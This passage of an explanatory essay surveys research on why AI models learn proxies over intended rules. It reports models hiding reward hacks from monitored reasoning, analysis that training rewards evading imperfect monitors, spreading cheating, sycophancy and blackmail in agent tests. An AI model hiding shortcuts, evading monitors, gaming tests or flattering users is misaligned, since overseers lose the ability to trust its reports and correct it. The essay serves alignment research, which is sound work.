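Models sometimes learn the intended rule even when a proxy fits the training data perfectly. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on an abstract rule in which different symbols play different roles. In the most biased training data, each symbol always had the same role, so a model could learn these associations instead of the rule. When the roles were reversed, models trained with 100 symbols failed, but models trained with a larger vocabulary succeeded.

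As with the verbs added to SCAN, the likeliest explanation is that the larger vocabulary made the intended rule the simpler one.

Simplicity can also favour the proxy. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared a model given all its earlier reasoning with one given only the current subtask. The first model can express the right rule with little added complexity, but it can also fit the training data by using clues from outside the subtask that fail when the surrounding text changes. They conclude that a bias towards simplicity selects this shortcut over the right rule. Giving the model only the current subtask rules the shortcut out.

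Christiano's idea of hiding information about people from a network works in a similar way. It is harder to carry out because an honest reporter also needs a lot of information about people and their language.

### Following instructions or sounding familiar

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, looked for proxies in reward models, which score other models' responses during training. Each reward model had to judge which of two responses followed an instruction better. The researchers created 69 distribution shifts, each with different datasets for training and testing.

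In one promising result, a reward model based on LLaMA-30B and trained on Python programming problems chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. But in other tests, following the instruction conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. In a simplified version of one test, the instruction asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient answer in these tests. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and they repeated common human misconceptions.

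Clymer and colleagues compared the trained reward model's choices with those of a much cruder method, which picks whichever response is more predictable for the original language model. The reward model agreed with the cruder method on 70% of test examples and picked the correct response on 66%. So "prefer the more predictable response" described its choices slightly better than "prefer the response that follows the instruction".

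One explanation is that the less surprising response was usually the right one during training, so familiarity was a useful clue. But how useful the clue was in training only weakly predicted how much the two methods' mistakes later overlapped (a correlation of 0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that reward models pick up on personas common in internet text, such as a helpful or agreeable person, though they consider the evidence for this weak.

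If they are right, the models adopted the proxy because pretraining had made it easy to learn and ordinary instructions rarely contradicted it. This would support the earlier objection that models can learn to be people-pleasers from human text as readily as honest advisers. Larger models did no better on average on the tests for specific proxies.

Methods that read a model's internals helped somewhat. The best one took the difference between the average activations for good and bad responses, then scored new responses along that direction. Clymer and colleagues measured each method's improvement over the crude method on the 15 hardest shifts, adjusted for what the model could do after training on examples like those in the test. The best method scored 12% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 4%, out of a maximum of about 48%.

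Ordinary fine-tuning was still more accurate when the training and test examples came from the same dataset (94% versus 86%). Developers who chose a method by this standard measure would have picked the one that generalized worse. Even the best method scored around chance or below on 6 of the 15 shifts. The models are old, so these scores are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

### A penalty for mentioning shortcuts

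*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a more recent case at Google, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. A shortcut here is a way to get a good score without doing the task properly, such as writing code that only works on the test cases. Developers wanted the model to stop taking shortcuts, but it could also avoid some of the penalty by no longer writing about them.

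Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives these figures for the run:

| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Judging by its solutions, the model seems to have taken more shortcuts, but anyone who looked only at its reasoning might have concluded that it was taking far fewer. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to about 46.

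In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, the model wrote about shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model not to mention them. The model learned the proxy here because the feedback favoured it over the intended rule. A model that took a shortcut without mentioning it could keep the benefit and avoid the penalty.

The model may not have learned a general rule of hiding its misbehaviour, since it still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end. The penalty may have made certain words less likely without teaching the model anything about who reads its reasoning. Asking the model directly whether it had taken a shortcut would help distinguish these possibilities, because a model that had only learned to avoid certain words in its reasoning might still admit it.

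The run was also small and did not contribute to any production model, and other models might react differently. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, so Gemini models might find it easier to leave things out.

Google uses the case to explain why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. This reasoning is valuable evidence about what a model is doing, and penalizing it can make it less informative without improving the model's behaviour.

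### When breaking a rule pays

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives more generally. An agent receives a reward for completing its task and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking the rule raises the agent's expected reward for the task by 0.3, and the penalty is 1. Breaking the rule then increases the agent's expected total reward, including the penalty, if the monitor catches fewer than 30% of violations.

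Under these conditions, reward favours an agent that treats safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what the developers want. More training can make this worse. If the monitor catches 40% of violations at first, the agent earns more reward by obeying, but it may learn to evade the monitor until it earns more by breaking the rule.

Separate training on good behaviour may not solve this. If an agent can tell that training apart from training on tasks, it can learn to follow safety rules only during the training on good behaviour and still fit the feedback from both.

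Baum's argument is about what the reward favours, and a network does not always learn that. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, for instance, a model that had first learned honesty under a large reward stayed mostly honest after the reward shrank.

A model that has learned to cheat in one setting may cheat in others. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes language models fine-tuned on examples of cheating that caused only minor harm. Their rate of successful cheating rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where cheating caused serious harm. The examples fit both "cheat when it does little harm" and "cheat whenever it works". The broader rule may be simpler, because it doesn't require the model to judge how much harm the cheating would do. But all the tasks had a similar structure, which probably made it easier for cheating to spread.

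Evidence is mixed on whether cheating leads to other bad behaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, followed up an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment in an RL only* includes a comment about an OpenAI training run that produced no such behaviour on some of the same tests. But the OpenAI model rarely cheated successfully, so it had little cheating to generalize from.

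*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The lower rate is good news about their behaviour, but it fits both the rule "don't cheat" and the rule "don't cheat where a test would notice".

Researchers could learn more by measuring what training favours while it happens. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a method for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common. The method might show directly whether a proxy spreads because it earns more reward. Researchers now mostly infer this from the result of training.

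### Telling the model who is judging

If developers know how their feedback is flawed, they can include that information in training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) adds a label describing the evaluator to each training example. When the model is deployed, the label describes a better evaluator than any in training. This is meant to make the model associate its bad habits with the flawed evaluators and drop those habits when the label changes.

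In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to judge whether the answer was right. The reward depended on a number *s*, which measured how much the evaluator liked agreement:

| User's answer | Reward for "correct" | Reward for "incorrect" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | *s* | 1 |

During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If its values were evenly spread, accepting a wrong answer earned 1 on average, exactly as much as rejecting it. A model that didn't know *s* therefore had no clear reason to change its habits. Before training, it accepted 47.4% of wrong answers, and after training without labels it accepted 47.9%. (The reward also included some technical adjustments.)

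With labels that revealed *s*, the model could learn to reject wrong answers when the evaluator was strict. Harris and colleagues then tested it with a label for an evaluator who didn't value agreement at all, stricter than any in training. The model accepted only 21.6% of wrong answers, and its overall accuracy was 74%, compared with 52% without labels. When the researchers shuffled the labels so they no longer matched the evaluators, the benefit disappeared.

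The model learned to use the labels in six of nine runs, but kept its original habit of agreeing with users in the other three. Only the random seed differed between runs, so the same data and rewards could lead to either rule.

In the other experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on political articles, each labelled with its progressive or conservative slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. An AI judge rated 64.8% of the results as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. The original model scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented slightly less than half of the drop caused by fine-tuning. The judge was closely related to the model that wrote the training articles, which may have affected the scores.

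In the arithmetic experiment, the model stayed sycophantic after ordinary training because it was already sycophantic and the rewards were roughly tied. In the political experiment, every training article was slanted, so the feedback favoured the wrong behaviour. Labels helped in both cases because they let the model treat flawed feedback differently from good feedback.

Even when this works, the model may have learned to give whatever answer the described evaluator would like. An evaluator who knows everything would like the true answer. But the model has to generalize from evaluators with known flaws to one with none, and the labels can only describe flaws that developers have noticed. For example, a label saying that an evaluator prefers agreement doesn't account for the evaluator being fooled when a thief covers a camera with a picture.

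### Giving reasons with the rules

Developers can also influence which rule a model learns by explaining what the rule is for. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 gives reasons for most of its guidance and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Anthropic worries that a narrow rule can teach the wrong lesson. If a model always has to recommend professional help when someone is upset, even when this doesn't help, it might learn to put protecting itself ahead of the person's needs.

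Examples alone don't determine which reason a model learns, because they fit many. A model that refuses to blackmail anyone in a thousand training stories may have learned not to harm people, or only how to behave in stories of that kind. In May 2026, Anthropic reported a result that fits the second possibility. Training Claude on situations close to a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents improved its score on that test, but not on separate audits that the training hadn't targeted. Anthropic calls such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall. The narrow rule probably survived because nothing in training contradicted it.

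Training worked better when it included reasons. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good responses alone cut the rate of blackmail in one test from 22% to 15%, while training on responses that also included ethical deliberation cut it to 3%. A small dataset in which Claude advises people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as one 28 times larger that imitated the test. Documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also improved Claude's behaviour, although they looked nothing like the tests.

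In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how explanations affect what a model learns from examples. Before fine-tuning, they trained models on documents that discuss the intended values. These included invented memos, research reports and blog posts, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

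This is unusually clear evidence about inductive bias in language models. The fine-tuning examples were the same, so they must have fitted both sets of values, and the documents used in earlier training determined which set the model learned. Developers can therefore influence which values a model learns from ambiguous examples, without having to find an example that rules out the alternatives. However, the method might work equally well with documents that describe bad values.

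Training a model to reason about principles can also help it apply principles that weren't in its training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained five models to reason about how to apply whatever principles they are given. On new principles, their responses won between 82.5% and 94.7% of comparisons with responses from models that had only received the principles in their instructions, and between 66.8% and 86.9% against models that were also prompted to reflect. The improvement extended to medical and financial principles, which were far from the training material.

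These results support the view that language models already have many of the concepts developers care about, and that the right training can select them. They are weaker evidence about whether models are honest when no one can check their answers. A judge can recognize blackmail or decide which of two responses better follows a principle, but a model that had learned to give the reasons its judges find convincing could also do well on such tests.
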